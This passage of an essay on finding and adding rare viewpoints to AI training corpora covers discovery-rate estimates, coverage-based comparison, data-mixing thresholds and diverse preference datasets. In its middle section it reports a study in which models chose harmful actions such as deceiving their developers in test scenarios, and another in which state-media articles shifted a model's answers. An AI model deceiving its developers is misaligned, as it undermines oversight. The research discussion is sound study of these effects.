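For longer forecasts, Raghunathan and colleagues estimate how many types occur at each combination of frequencies across the sources, then search for the budget split that should find the most new types. They tested this on genetic data from 45,000 people with European, African, East Asian or Latino ancestry. Starting from 100,000 sampled mutations per group, they allocated a budget of 3 million more. Optimising the allocation raised the number of new variants found by 10%, which is useful but far less than a reader might expect from the factor of 42.

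Allocation by discovery rate rewards sorting errors, a weakness that matters for opinions. If someone mistakes ten oddly worded web statements for new positions, the web's rate rises from 0.12% to 0.22%, and an interview's apparent value falls from 42 web statements to 23. Researchers should therefore reread the singletons before moving any money. They also need a pilot sample from each candidate source, since no one can estimate a discovery rate for a community that nobody has interviewed.

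Language can be a misleading guide for choosing sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A developer who added Uyghur web text to represent Uyghur speakers would partly be adding state media.

### Comparing two collections

Suppose one community has 20 equally common positions on some question and another has 200. A researcher who collects 50 statements from each will find about 18 positions in the first and 44 in the second. The second community seems to have 2.4 times as many positions, when it has ten times as many. Equal samples are unfair to the more varied community because they capture a smaller share of its positions.

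In 2012, Anne Chao and the ecologist Lou Jost proposed comparing samples at equal coverage instead. At 90% coverage, the researcher would have found 18 positions in the first community and 180 in the second, which is the correct ratio. Reaching that coverage takes about 45 statements from the first and 460 from the second. In practice, a researcher estimates each sample's coverage from its singletons and calculates how many positions the more complete sample would contain if it were reduced to the other's coverage.

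Both collections need the same codebook and the same treatment of copies, because deduplicating only one would change the number of positions that appear only once in it, and so its apparent coverage. Comparing collections at equal coverage also gives little information about the rarest positions. Two collections could have the same number of positions at 99% coverage while one has hundreds more in the last 1%.

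### Whether a model learns from added text

Adding a few documents to a corpus may have no effect. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with made-up biographies. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies unless they made up at least about 30% of the mix. At 20%, it knew almost none even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it reduces prediction errors most, which leaves out facts that come up too rarely.

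Models may be able to learn rare viewpoints despite the 30% threshold, because that share covers a great many unrelated facts, and each biography made up only about a millionth of the mix. A viewpoint with a thousand documents in the Olmo 3 mix has about a quarter of that share, but larger models have lower thresholds. A moral position may also be easier to learn than a stranger's birth date because it resembles other positions. The threshold is still a reason to distrust tests on tiny models, which may gain nothing from rare text that a large model would learn. The Olmo 3 team used such tests to choose its topic weights.

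Experiments on attitudes are more encouraging. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. The test described situations in which an AI could act as its developers intended or do something harmful, such as deceiving them. A model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. On questions that the synthetic documents hadn't covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

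The effect lasted through later training. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained with the added documents. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

A value learned from added data can also fade during later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals partly because developers pay it little attention. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents and another on a similar number of questions and answers. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction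 training, there was almost no difference between them, with scores of 52.2% and 51.7%. The comparison also favoured the documents, which contained about 27 times as much relevant text.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that training order may explain why their effect faded and the one Tice and colleagues found did not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added documents after the model had learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before.

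In a third experiment, reported in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on real newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government, then gave it standard English-language post-training. After training on only 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Such text is already common. Waight and colleagues found passages from state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of one open corpus. Only 12% of these documents came from known government or news sites.

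So a modest amount of text can change how a model answers. But all three experiments used many documents that pushed in one direction on a familiar subject. None tested whether a model can learn a position absent from its corpus, which anyone collecting missing viewpoints would want to know.

Fieldwork also produces far less text than these experiments use. Even the late version of the experiment by Tice and colleagues used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, whereas 500 interviews of 10,000 tokens each would supply 5 million. A developer could have an AI system rewrite the interviews many times, but the rewriting might distort them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents from one AI model led to a score of 46.7%, while another model's documents from the same templates led to 37.3%.

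### What diverse preference datasets reach

Developers also collect views in later training, through datasets in which people rate or choose between a model's answers. Two of these datasets were designed for diversity. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, held with 21 models. In some, participants raised something that mattered to them or that people in their community disagreed about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

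Before collecting the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries. They used two scales based on the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. People's preferences varied widely, but 21 models' responses in English were nearly always secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of human preferences.

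This limits what raters can teach a model. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Zhang and colleagues told the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", and the figure rose to 60%. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers barely moved towards the chosen values. When models were trained on the more varied sets, an AI judge preferred their answers to the original model's about 70 to 90% of the time.

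A single instruction was enough to produce the traditional answers, so the model must have learned them already. Community Alignment therefore helps mainly with views that a model has learned but doesn't express unless instructed. A person who believes that nobody should sell the first catch can choose an answer saying so only if a model writes one.

Views missing from pretraining data are more likely to enter alignment data through what participants write themselves. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of the Community Alignment comparisons, and PRISM participants described their values in their own words. Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening messages of PRISM conversations by topic. It sorted 70% into 22 topics and left 30% unassigned, and unusual subjects might be among the unassigned messages. A researcher could sort the 1,500 descriptions of values with an open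 codebook and calculate their discovery rate, though no published study seems to have done so. The result would apply to a limited population, because PRISM's participants all spoke English, worked through an online platform, and were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

### New text, repeated text or later training

| Method | Suits views that are | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect new text | Absent | Costly, and may supply too little text for the model to learn from |
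| Repeat or rephrase existing text | Rare | Cannot add a view that the corpus lacks |
| Change later training | Present but unexpressed | Can hide other views |

Repeating text takes little effort once someone has found it. Gu and colleagues got models to learn more by adding short restatements of the same facts, or by dropping some facts so that the rest came up more often. Dropping viewpoints makes less sense, since it would discard positions that somebody had worked to collect.

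Later training strongly influences which views a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers quickly changed the models' stances. Training one small Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, while training it on a synthetic dataset raised its share of supportive answers by 15. Training on standard preference data then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances. It had more effect when Bhatia and colleagues made the two answers differ in values.

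*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) recommends further pretraining on selected text only after cheaper interventions have failed. That order makes sense for a value that a developer can name and the model already knows. If the corpus lacks the view, trying the cheaper interventions first could waste effort, so a developer should search the corpus before trying them. The paper's method for selecting text also compares documents with a target value, so it can't find positions that nobody has thought of.

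### Objections to collecting by estimate

An estimate that 18 positions are missing doesn't identify any of them, so a developer can't use it to decide what text to write or buy. But a discovery rate can show that interviews are finding new positions and web searches are not, and the interviews themselves identify those positions.

A harder objection is that a view isn't valuable just because it is rare. Some rare views are false or cruel, and Chao1 counts a call for violence as one type, just as it counts the rule about the first catch. A collector therefore has to judge the value of new positions as well as count them.

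For a harmful view, it may be better to include text that explains who holds it and why others reject it than to remove the view entirely, while still leaving out dangerous instructions. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out most discussion of AI reduced harmful choices from 45% to 31%, while adding examples of AI behaving well to unfiltered text reduced them to 9%. Many of those examples described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. The results from Chinese state media suggest that text can cause problems when it repeats one side without challenge.

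Some communities may not want outsiders to collect their knowledge. If collectors go wherever they find the most new positions, they will tend to end up in small communities that have published little, sometimes by choice. A community can build technology without giving its data away, as one Māori broadcaster has done by keeping control of its recordings. Someone who agrees to an interview hasn't necessarily agreed to let it train a commercial model, so collectors should ask about each separately. If a community refuses, researchers can record that its views are missing and leave them out.

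Finally, developers could optimise a published coverage figure for its own sake. In the example with 10,000 statements, adding 10,000 more statements of common positions would halve the missing mass without adding any new positions. Deleting the 12 singletons would bring it to zero, even though the corpus would lose 12 positions. Outside auditors could make this harder by drawing and sorting their own samples from the unfiltered text. They could also test for rare positions without telling developers which ones.

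### Who should choose the viewpoints

People who want broad representation see a missing viewpoint as a fault in itself. Kirk and colleagues object to treating raters as a "generic human" and want more people to help set the norms for AI. Richness is a natural measure for people with this view because it counts a small community's position as fully as a popular one. However, PRISM's participants were divided about the aim. On average, they rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 out of 100, with a wide spread.

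Others would choose viewpoints by the strength of the arguments for them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh promote compassion for animals because they expect advanced AI to affect animals on an enormous scale, which would be a reason to teach AI that compassion even if few people shared it. Someone who takes this approach doesn't need a corpus to mirror public opinion, but still has some reason to look for rare views, since a good argument may have few supporters.

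A third approach is voting. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of combining preferences, should guide how developers handle conflicting feedback. Community Alignment makes this easier to try because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. But a belief held by one adult in 10,000 would rarely be among the options people vote on, and would almost never win.

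These approaches conflict more over which views a finished model should express than over what it should be trained on, since all three require a model that has learned the views in question. That favours collecting text broadly for pretraining, with exceptions for dangerous material and for communities that refuse, and leaving the choice between views to later training. But 6,400 articles were enough to change a model's answers even after standard post-training, so deciding how much pretraining text to include for each view is partly a decision about which views the model's answers will favour.
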